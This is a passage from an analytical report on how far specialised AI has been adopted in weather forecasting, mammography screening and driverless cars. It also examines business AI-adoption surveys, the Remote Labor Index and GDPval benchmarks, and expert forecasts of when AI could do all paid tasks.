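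The most serious worry was that a system trained on past weather would fail when the weather broke records. Zhang and colleagues found evidence of this in GraphCast and two similar models, which underestimated how often records fell and by how much. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, argue that the test was partly to blame. Anyone who looks only at days when a record fell will find that even a perfect forecast of the average was too low. A better test also includes days when no record fell, and asks what probability each system gave to a record. One way to score this is

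score = (p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability of a record, o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. If a record falls after an AI ensemble gave it a 30% chance and a physics ensemble gave it 10%, they score 0.49 and 0.81. If no record falls, they score 0.09 and 0.01, so a system can't win by predicting disaster every day.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles, including a small version of GenCast, on the weather of 2022. The AI systems beat ECMWF's physics ensemble on record heat and cold at nearly every forecast length. As the records became more extreme, their lead on wind shrank but their lead on heat grew, partly because the physics ensemble predicted extreme heat records too often. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) found that 39–45% of heat records exceeded every forecast in the physics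 ensemble, compared with 9–17% for Google's WeatherNext 2. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found that GraphCast also beat the physics forecast on records when judged by how accurate each forecast could be after recalibration. The fear that AI can't forecast unprecedented weather therefore looks exaggerated, at least for temperature.

AI forecasting still depends on physics. *MAUSAM* (2025) explains that ECMWF trained AIFS on reconstructions of past weather and on its own estimates of current conditions, both of which it makes by combining observations with a physics model. AIFS also starts each forecast from such an estimate. AI can predict next week's weather from today's, but ECMWF still needs physics to estimate today's weather over an ocean with few instruments.

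Research has continued after this success. In May 2026 ECMWF upgraded both systems, and AIFS began forecasting waves and snow cover. ECMWF (2026) reports that it does better than the physics model on both. At the same time, ECMWF stopped running GraphCast, the model that had surprised forecasters. Newer specialised systems had replaced it within two and a half years of its publication.

### Medical scans

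In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. He was roughly right about some scans. In January 2020 Google researchers reported that their system had outperformed all six radiologists in a test of reading mammograms for breast cancer. But in 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology.

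Companies usually build these systems by training a neural network on scans from patients whose diagnoses are known, so that it learns which patterns go with disease and can score new scans. In the United States, a company needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell such a product as a medical device. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) counts 1,614 entries on the agency's list in September 2026, 76% of them in radiology. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes a study that found few devices in many specialties with large numbers of patients.

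Authorisation lets companies sell these 1,230 devices, but doesn't show that any hospital has bought them. Most of the devices do one small job, such as flagging a possible stroke on a head scan. A radiologist looking at the same scan would also notice a tumour or a fractured skull. To cover everything she might notice, a hospital would have to buy, connect and monitor many separate devices.

The best evidence of what AI can do in practice comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), published in *The Lancet*, gives the final results. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. For about half the women in the trial, a commercial AI system scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist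 read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*).

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

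Cancers that appear between screenings are the most important outcome, because many are tumours that the radiologists missed. The rates in HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) imply that about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the double-reading group had such cancers. AusDoc's headline reported this as a 12% cut, but a difference of 11 women could easily be chance. By a rough calculation, the true effect could be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to show that screening with AI was not appreciably worse, and it did show this.

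The increase in the share of cancers found is less likely to be chance (epocrates gives p = 0.031). But screening also finds some tumours that would have grown too slowly to do harm, so the increase is not all benefit. The AI group had fewer large tumours found between screenings, which suggests that at least some of the earlier diagnoses were useful.

The radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. (Despite that headline, the AI group had slightly fewer interval cancers, which are those found between screenings.) But at least one radiologist still read every scan. The trial showed that AI could replace most second readings, but not whether it could replace the first.

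Saving time on one task needn't reduce the number of radiologists. Suppose a radiologist spends a third of her week on scans that AI can help with, and AI cuts that work by 44%, saving her about 15% of her week. If demand for radiology grows by 5% a year, her workload will return to its earlier level in a little over three years. She also decides which scans patients need, discusses results with surgeons and takes tissue samples. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* gives the staff shortage as a reason to adopt AI, and Gommers told AJMC that AI could free radiologists for other work and shorten waiting times.

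Evidence also takes a long time to collect. The MASAI trial began enrolling women in April 2021, tracked cancers that appeared in the two years after each screening, and published its final results in January 2026. By then the software it had tested was nearly five years old. No other randomised trial of its kind had reported results, so a hospital that wanted equally good evidence about a system for reading chest X-rays would have to wait for another trial.

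### Driverless cars

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. It opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by IIHS, a road-safety institute funded by American insurers. By November 2026, Waymo was operating in 15 American cities, Paoletto reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

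Waymo's robotaxi service grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* predicted that at this rate it would probably reach a million a week by early 2026. By November 2026 it had reached a little over half a million, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). With 4,488 cars, that is about 16 rides per car per day.

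Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains how the system works. One part combines data from cameras, lasers and radar so the car can react quickly. Another, which Waymo trained using Google's general-purpose model Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the next lane is clear, this part can prompt the car to turn round instead of driving past. A third part predicts what other road users will do and plans a path. These models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them. Separate software checks each path before the car follows it.

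By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same cities, adjusts for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and corrects for injury crashes that people don't report.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
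| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

In crashes between vehicles, Waymo's advantage is largest at junctions, where it had 96% fewer injury crashes. Its advantage is smallest in front-to-rear crashes, with 48% fewer, perhaps because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

Independent evidence mostly agrees with the company's figures, which deserve some suspicion because they are about its own product. IIHS examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. After removing duplicate reports and scrapes that ordinary drivers would not report to the police, it found 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers. The reduction in all crashes was only 35% in San Francisco and 76% in Phoenix.

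Neither comparison shows how often the cars kill people. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, so they would be involved in only about three over the distance Waymo has driven, too few for a reliable comparison. Waymo's human benchmark also excludes freeways, where the company had problems.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on a freeway near San Francisco. In another incident, a Waymo tried to get around police cars that were slowing the traffic. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in the rest of the country. It had also suspended driverless freeway rides after similar incidents in May. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows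 the regulator that it has fixed the problem.

Waymo also issued two recalls, which appear to cover the whole fleet. One is for entering closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. The other is for failing to follow hand signals at junctions, a fault Waymo had already fixed with a software update.

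### Whether rare road situations need general AI

A person who drives 13,000 miles a year for 60 years covers 780,000 miles. If a strange situation arises once every 10 million miles, she will probably never meet it, but Waymo's cars would already have met it about 27 times. There are many such situations, and when a person does meet one, she can use what she knows about the rest of the world. Even if she has never seen a sofa fall off a lorry, she knows that sofas are heavy and that lorry drivers brake. This use of general knowledge in unfamiliar situations is the best reason to think that driving everywhere requires general AI.

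Waymo's engineers seem to accept part of this argument, since they use Gemini's knowledge of the world to interpret rare scenes. They also adapted Genie 3, a general-purpose model that generates artificial environments, to create scenes for their cars to practise in. The adapted model can simulate a tornado or an encounter with an elephant (Waymo, 2026), which would be very hard to arrange on a real road.

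But the cars got into trouble in November over road works and police officers, which are routine, and a specialised system ought to be able to learn about them from enough examples. Yet Waymo had changed its system after the freeway incidents in May, and its cars still entered construction areas. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo also updated its software to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, but most of the violations that regulators are investigating happened after the update.

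These failures suggest that neither more examples nor general knowledge is enough to handle road works. The 271 million miles should have provided plenty of examples, and part of the system was trained using Gemini, which should have provided general knowledge, though the smaller models in the cars may have lost some of it.

Waymo can also rely on people for general ability. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that remote staff can step in when a car has a problem, and he objects to calling the result autonomous driving. A car that has a problem on a city street can usually stop and wait for help, but on a freeway stopping may be the most dangerous thing it can do. A specialised system with human help can therefore do a lot of city driving without handling every rare case, but it must be much more capable to drive safely on freeways.

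Rare mistakes are also more serious in a fleet than among human drivers. One tired person who misreads a row of cones doesn't make the next driver misread it, but Waymo's cars run the same software, so they can repeat a mistake. Three of them entered the same closure.

### How close the four came to exhaustion

| Application | Evidence of expert performance | Use since then | Main obstacles to further use |
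|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes of single proteins | 2020 | worldwide from 2021 | too little data on complexes and motion |
| Global weather forecasts | 2023 | ECMWF operations from 2025 | local detail, reliance on physics for starting conditions |
| Mammograms | 2020 | still mostly as an aid to radiologists | slow trials, liability, one product per task |
| City driving | about 2023 | 15 American cities in 2026 | rare cases, regulation, cost of cars and mapping |

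Protein prediction is the only one of the four close to technical exhaustion, and only for single proteins with a stable shape. It is probably also the closest to economic exhaustion. Biologists can look up predicted structures for free, so there can be few worthwhile uses that are still too expensive.

Weather services could adopt AI cheaply because they already had the observations, computers and customers. They could also run an AI system beside the old one and compare the two every day. AI has further uses in local forecasting and in countries with few weather stations, so its uses in forecasting are still some way from being exhausted in either sense.

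Medical imaging and driving are much further from it. Waymo's total rose by about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, based on the March figure of 220 million in Quartz (2026). Americans drive roughly 800 billion miles in three months, so Waymo accounted for about one mile in 16,000. It would have to grow more than a thousandfold to do a tenth of American driving.

The consequences of a mistake explain much of the difference. If AlphaFold is wrong, a biologist finds out in the laboratory, and if an AI forecast looks odd, a meteorologist can check it against the physics model. A missed tumour or a driverless car's mistake in a construction area can kill somebody, so regulators want evidence first and companies worry about being sued. Access to data also matters, since AlphaFold and GraphCast learned from public archives that scientists had spent decades building, whereas Waymo had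 to collect its own driving data and hospitals can't freely share their patients' scans.

These four applications are famous successes, so they are a biased sample of specialised AI. General Motors put billions of dollars into Cruise, a rival to Waymo, but stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, a little over a year after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. IBM promoted Watson as an adviser on cancer treatment and later sold most of its health business. Including such failures would make specialised AI look slower to take over useful tasks. The sample is also biased in the other direction, because people rarely write about a specialised system once it works and has become boring. Machines have read the addresses on letters for decades, and that use may be much closer to economic exhaustion than any of these four.

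## How much possible use remains: adoption statistics and tests on paid work

Protein prediction and driving are near opposite extremes, and neither shows how much use is left for AI across a whole economy. Statistical agencies ask businesses whether they use AI, which shows how far companies have adopted the AI that exists. Researchers test how much more AI could do for companies by giving it jobs that people were once paid to do.

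### How many businesses use AI

The US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% said they had used AI in the previous two weeks (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). By 1 November 2026 the share was 25.0%, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the results by the consultant Kent Applied.

About a third of that rise came when the Bureau changed the wording of its question. Until November 2025 it asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", so a bakery that had a chatbot write its advertisements could honestly answer no. The new question covers any business function. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, puts adoption at 10% in September 2025 under the old question and 17.3% in November under the new one.

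The Bureau changed the question again in October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, wondered whether the new wording would affect the answers. It seems to have made little difference, as the share was 24.6% just before the change and 24.2% just after.

Large companies use AI most. In Willison's averages up to early October 2026, 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 27.9% of those with 50 to 99 and between 21% and 24% in every smaller group. Differences between industries are wider. In May 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put use at 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance and about 14% in retail. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses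 Are Using Artificial Intelligence* lists farming, transport and construction among the industries that lag.

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, surveys only businesses with at least 10 employees. It found that 13.5% of them used AI in 2024 and 20% in 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). Large companies were more likely to use AI than businesses overall. Roughly two in five did in 2024, according to Dell'Anna and Yilmaz's *AI on the rise among European businesses* (2025). Adoption also varies widely by country. Luxtoday's *20% of EU companies already use artificial intelligence* (2025) gives 42% for Denmark and 5.2% for Romania.

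The newest European figures come from Finland. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports that 55% of businesses used AI, up 17 percentage points in a year. In publishing and IT services, 96% did. At that level, asking whether a business uses AI is almost no longer useful, because a publisher that has tried one chatbot and a publisher that has automated half its work both answer yes.

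### Why surveys disagree

Other surveys report far higher shares, partly because they count employees instead of companies. In an economy with 95 companies of 10 employees each and five of 1,000 each, if 15 of the small companies and all five large ones use AI, then 20% of companies use it, but those companies employ 87% of workers. In the actual American economy, companies with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of companies and employ 56% of workers.

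Those last figures come from *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note that compares the Census results with two other surveys. In the Real-Time Population Survey, workers report whether they use generative AI for their jobs. In the Survey of Business Uncertainty, executives report which of seven AI technologies their companies use. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) adds two commercial sources: a survey by the consultancy McKinsey and payment records from Ramp, a company that manages business spending.

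| Source | What counts as use | What the percentage is of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, December 2025 | any business function, past two weeks | US businesses | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | generative AI for one's job | US workers | 41% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | a payment for AI that month | businesses in Ramp's US data | 55.9% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | any of seven technologies | US workers, by employer | 78% |
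| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | regular use in at least one function | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | nearly 90% |

Allen thinks the biggest reason for the differences is probably whom each survey samples and what it counts. But counting employees leaves most of the gap between 18% and 78% unexplained. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) weighted the Census answers by employment, and the result rose only to 32%. Hearing a list of seven technologies, including robotics and image processing, probably reminds executives of systems they would otherwise forget. Allen also suggests that senior managers may feel pressure to say they use AI, and that Census respondents may still take the question to mean substantial use.

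McKinsey's figure is high for similar reasons. Over a third of its respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Each respondent answers for the whole organisation, so a bank counts as a user even if only one marketing team regularly uses a chatbot to write emails.

The figures weighted by employment are a better guide to where AI could do more work, since most people work for large companies. But they don't measure how much of people's work AI does.

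### Specialised AI in the statistics

Most surveys count machine vision and chatbots together, but a few make it possible to separate them roughly. In the Survey of Business Uncertainty, 78% of employees work at companies that use some kind of AI, and 54% work at companies that use large language models. So about 24% work at companies that use another kind of AI, such as robots or machine learning for data, but no language model.

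Statistics Netherlands' *AI technologies* (2025) lists the seven technologies Eurostat asks about, which include image recognition, speech recognition and process automation as well as text generation. According to Luxtoday, text analysis was the most common in 2025, used by 11.8% of businesses, followed by generating pictures, video or sound (9.5%), generating text or speech (8.8%) and speech recognition (7.2%). TechRound's 2023 figures for two older uses were much lower, at 3% for process automation and 2.2% for image recognition.

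American data from before ChatGPT are more useful, because nearly all the AI that businesses could buy then was specialised. *AI Adoption in America* (2023) examined a 2018 survey of 850,000 companies and found that fewer than 6% used any of five technologies, including machine vision and voice recognition.

Such low numbers could mean that companies hadn't yet adopted many worthwhile uses of specialised AI, or that most companies had no such use. An accountant's office has nothing for machine vision to inspect, so it may have no uses left for that technology even though it has never bought any. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) offers some support for the first explanation. It found that image recognition and process automation were the two AI uses most strongly associated with higher productivity. But more productive companies can also afford more technology,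 so the association doesn't prove that a company without image recognition would gain from it.

The surveys probably also undercount specialised AI. The Census question gives machine learning as an example of AI, and nearly every business with an email account relies on a spam filter that uses it. If owners answered literally, reported adoption would be close to 100%. They evidently don't think of spam filters as AI, and they may not think of the fraud detection in their card readers or the route planning in their delivery software as AI either. The surveys therefore barely count the uses most likely to be near economic exhaustion.

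### How much work AI does inside a company

Companies that use AI tend to use it in only a few parts of their business. The Census Bureau asked about 15 business functions, and 57% of the businesses that used AI did so in three or fewer. Sales and marketing was the most common, at 52%, followed by strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Bonney and colleagues found that businesses were among the least likely to use AI in distribution, production and sourcing. As a rough illustration, if a quarter of businesses used AI in an average of three of the 15 functions, AI would be used in 5% of all the business functions where it could be.

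Even in businesses that use AI, it mostly helps people with their work. Tabarrok reports that 10% of these businesses said AI had taken over a task from an employee. Within that 10%, the share that had handed over "a large number" of tasks rose from 2.4% to 7.1% in two years. Since about a fifth of businesses used AI, roughly one American business in 700 had handed over that many tasks.

Slightly more of the businesses using AI, 11%, said it had introduced a task that nobody had been doing, the kind of new work that Autor and colleagues couldn't measure. Yes-or-no answers are a crude measure, but they suggest that new uses for AI are appearing about as often as AI takes over existing tasks.

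Hours of use are low as well. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, about 4% of a 40-hour week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their companies over the previous three years. *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that 42% of smaller European companies used AI or software that helps to manage staff, but most of those users called their use limited and experimental.

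The best-known data on how AI use is spread across occupations come from the Anthropic Economic Index, which matches conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to the tasks that an American government database lists for each occupation. The first edition, in February 2025, found that people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 36% of occupations, but for at least three quarters of the tasks in only about 4%. Computing and mathematical work, which employs about 3% of American workers, accounted for 37% of the conversations. By January 2026, the share of occupations in which people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks had risen to 49%.

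The index comes closer than any business survey to counting tasks. But a task can qualify even if most people in the occupation have never given it to Claude, and the index doesn't show whether Claude did it well. It also covers only one company's general-purpose model, so it leaves out tools such as a radiologist's scan reader or a factory's inspection camera.

### Whether finding the uses would take a decade

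People in AI sometimes call the unused potential of existing models an overhang. In *AI is Racing Forward*, a late 2024 essay published by Second Thoughts, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman thought that if developers stopped improving their models that day, people would spend "a decade finding all the applications". He credited the observation to a friend, Rob L'Heureux, and didn't explain how either of them had arrived at ten years. One of his examples was a project that used a model to search 84 million pages of property records in a few days for illegal clauses restricting by race who could live in a house. The model had not been built for property records, so somebody had to think of using it that way.

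Narayanan and Kapoor also expect slow progress, but for a different reason. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* separates inventing a method, turning it into products, getting people to use the products, and reorganising work around them, which is the slowest stage. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and only later rebuilt their factories around many small ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

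If the hard part is thinking of uses, a good idea can spread quickly once one company has had it, and AI models can help people come up with more. Knowing that another hospital has reorganised to use AI saves a hospital only some of the trouble, so uses will spread more slowly if reorganising is the hard part.

The Census data fit both accounts. In an earlier round of questions, in winter 2023–24, the most common reason businesses gave for not using AI was that it didn't apply to them. Some were surely right, but a plumber who said this may not have considered having a chatbot write quotes and chase unpaid bills, which is Newman's point. Tabarrok also reports that 64% of AI users had changed nothing about the business in order to use AI, and only 15% had built new workflows. By Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, most of these companies have yet to reorganize their work around AI, as factories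 had to do to get the full benefit of electric motors.

Ten years also seems a reasonable rough figure for the United States. The share of businesses using AI there rose by 7.7 percentage points in the year to November 2026. At that rate, the remaining 75% would take between nine and ten years to start using it, whereas Finland's remaining 45% would take less than three at the Finnish rate. Businesses that have only started using AI are also far from finding every application for it.

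This isn't a clean test of Newman's claim, because developers kept improving their models. Companies that adopted AI in 2026 were buying much better models than those of 2024, so adoption would probably have been slower with only the 2024 models. But there would also have been fewer applications to find, since those models couldn't do many of the things people now use AI for.

If Newman was roughly right, companies would have needed until the mid-2030s to exhaust the profitable uses of 2024's AI. Every improvement since 2024 has added uses before they could exhaust the earlier ones.

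### The Remote Labor Index

Surveys can't measure work that AI could do but nobody has given it. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this for freelance work done on a computer in *Remote Labor Index*. They started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where businesses hire freelancers, and removed those that would be hard to test. They advertised in the remaining 43 and bought samples of finished work, at an average of $41 per sample, from the freelancers who replied. After checking these and adding projects from elsewhere, they had 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis.

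Each project consists of the client's instructions, any files the freelancer needed, and the work the freelancer delivered. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the largest took more than 100 hours and cost over $10,000. An AI agent gets the same instructions and files. Three human judges then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The judges agreed 94% of the time.

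| AI agent | Projects completed | Approximate number out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% | 99 |

Manus scored highest of the six agents that Mazeika and colleagues tested. The later scores come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The best score rose by almost 39 percentage points in 13 months, while the share of American businesses using AI rose by about eight. The two percentages measure different things, but they suggest that ability was growing faster than adoption.

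The 2025 agents failed in fairly basic ways. Judges found poor quality in 46% of their work, missing pieces in 36%, damaged or unusable files in 18% and inconsistencies in 15%. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, and a house looked different from one drawing to the next. The few successes were mostly in sound editing, image generation, report writing and charts for websites. Mazeika and colleagues thought many failures happened because agents couldn't look at or listen to their work and correct it, especially in architecture, games and web development.

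Anthropic gives Fable 5.2 one score for all the projects, so it is not clear which kinds make up the 59% it still fails. The company advertises the model's ability to build 3D worlds, design hardware and make videos with sound, which are close to the tasks the 2025 agents did worst. Those agents' failures are therefore a poor guide to which projects Fable 5.2 fails.

The number of completed projects can also overstate their value. Manus's six projects had earned the freelancers $1,720, or 1.2% of the $143,991 for the whole set, so it had completed mostly cheap ones. To track value, Mazeika and colleagues propose a measure called autoflation:

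autoflation = 1 − (cost using the cheapest successful method for each project / cost using only freelancers)

If three projects cost $100, $200 and $700 with freelancers, and AI can complete the first two for $5 and $15 but fails the third, the total cost falls from $1,000 to $720. Autoflation is then 28%, although AI has completed two thirds of the projects.

Clients also face a cost that this measure leaves out, because they don't know in advance which projects the AI will get right. If a client tries AI first on a project that a freelancer would do for $200, the attempt might cost $20 and checking it might take $50 worth of time. If the AI fails, the client still has to hire the freelancer. With a 2.5% chance of success, the average cost is $70 + 0.975 × $200, or $265, which is more than hiring the freelancer directly. With a 41.3% chance it is about $187, a small saving. The client breaks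 even at 35%, so a rise from 2.5% to 30% would have changed almost nothing, while the rise from 30% to 41.3% makes AI worth trying. Adoption can therefore stay low for years while AI improves rapidly, and then increase quite suddenly.

### GDPval and the work that tests leave out

The same generation of models got very different results on OpenAI's GDPval, a test released in September 2025. Professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compared the AI's answer with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert's answer in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for its own GPT-5.2 that December.

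Models could score nearly 50% on GDPval and only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index because the two tests use different kinds of paid work. GDPval tasks mostly involve producing a document, spreadsheet or presentation from information supplied with the task. Mazeika and colleagues consider such results a sign that AI can help people with parts of their jobs, whereas their own Remote Labor Index measures whether it can complete a whole project. GDPval is therefore more relevant to a company that wants a first draft, and the Remote Labor Index to one that wants to stop hiring freelancers.

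Neither test includes physical work. The Remote Labor Index also excludes tutoring and other work with clients, project management and other work in teams, and anything whose results take a long time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. Even a score of 100% would leave AI untested on most of the work of a nurse, a builder or a sales manager.

Newman had warned about this kind of gap. He imagined a robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, gymnastics, swimming and climbing, and seems about to win everything else, but has never faced an opponent or played in a team. His examples of untested work included managing a room full of eight-year-olds and sorting out a team that was performing badly. A reader replied that sorting out the team was mainly a matter of access, and that an AI with the team's emails and messages would probably do it well. Such an AI may be able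 to diagnose the problem, but somebody still has to persuade the team to change.

The tests also provide little evidence about narrow AI, because the agents that take them are general-purpose models. Specialised software could already separate a singer's voice from a recording, one of the tasks the 2025 agents did well. Nobody has tried to complete all 240 projects with specialised systems alone, so the share they could have completed is unknown.

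Mazeika and colleagues explain why the distinction will matter if scores keep rising. The electronic calculator replaced the people who did sums for a living, but it couldn't do the jobs they took next. The researchers expect an AI that can do all of today's remote work to be general enough to learn new kinds of work as they appear. New tasks would then stop adding to the work left for narrow systems, because a general system could do them first.

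## What experts forecast, and how their task forecasts turned out

The Remote Labor Index shows how much freelance work AI can do now, but not whether specialised systems will be able to do the rest of people's work before a general system arrives. Several groups have asked AI experts about this, and some of the forecasts are now old enough to check.

### Narrow and broad systems in one survey

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, came closest to asking this report's question. In the summer of 2018 they approached people at random at three AI conferences, and 164 completed the survey. They asked respondents when AI would be able to do various shares of all the tasks people do for pay, at least as well as a typical person. The question had a narrow version, in which AI systems could cover the tasks collectively, and a broad version, in which a single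 system had to do them.

| Share of paid tasks | AI systems collectively | One broadly capable system |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2028 | not asked |
| 90% | 2043 | 2051 |
| 99% | 2068 | 2068 |

These are the median years by which respondents gave each milestone a 50% chance. Respondents expected narrow systems to transform work first, with half of all tasks within reach by 2028. But they expected a single system that could do 90% of tasks about 17 years before AI of any kind could do 99%. On these forecasts, a general system would arrive while there were still tasks that no specialised system could do, so technical exhaustion would not come first.

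A single system that can do 90% of tasks also satisfies the narrow version of the question, so a consistent forecaster can't put the narrow date later. The size of the gap between the two 90% dates therefore matters more than their order, and it is only seven or eight years. Even that gap is uncertain, because the averages, unlike the medians, put the single system about five years earlier. A few extremely distant answers can have this effect on an average.

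Gruetzemacher and colleagues couldn't imagine a broad system that could do only half of human tasks, so they didn't ask about one at the 50% level. Today's general-purpose models look quite like that. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, completes a little under half of the varied projects in the Remote Labor Index.

The median respondent also thought AI could already do 21.5% of paid tasks in 2018, and would be able to do 40% by 2023 and 60% by 2028. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check on these estimates. Experienced workers judged AI's output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from American occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in mid-2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. Those results are consistent with rapid progress in office work. But the study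 excluded physical work and included only tasks that language models could attempt, so the share of all paid tasks that AI can do must be lower.

### Every task and every job

Katja Grace, who ran the 2014 reading group on Bostrom's book, also leads the longest-running survey of AI researchers. In 2016 her team emailed 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the results. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) covers two later rounds, with 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

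In all three rounds, respondents forecast when single tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a history essay, would become feasible. The list had 32 tasks in 2016 and 39 in 2023. In the later rounds, "feasible" meant that one of the best-funded laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to.

Each person gave three points per task, for example a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The group's forecast is the year the average reaches 50%. If three people's curves are at 80%, 40% and 30% in 2050, the average is 50%, so the forecast is 2050.

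They also asked about human-level AI in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

| Year with a 50% chance | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
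| Every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Yet the forecasts for every occupation were 69 to 104 years later than those for every task. The researchers assigned the two questions to respondents at random, so a difference in opinion between the two groups is unlikely to explain the gap.

Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but they point out two differences between the questions. Only the people forecasting "every task" were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before forecasting "every occupation", respondents had to forecast four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, shop assistant and AI researcher) and name one they expected to be among the last automated, so they already had some hard cases in mind. The phrase "every task" may make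 people think of a long list of small jobs rather than difficult situations, such as a surgeon's patient bleeding unexpectedly.

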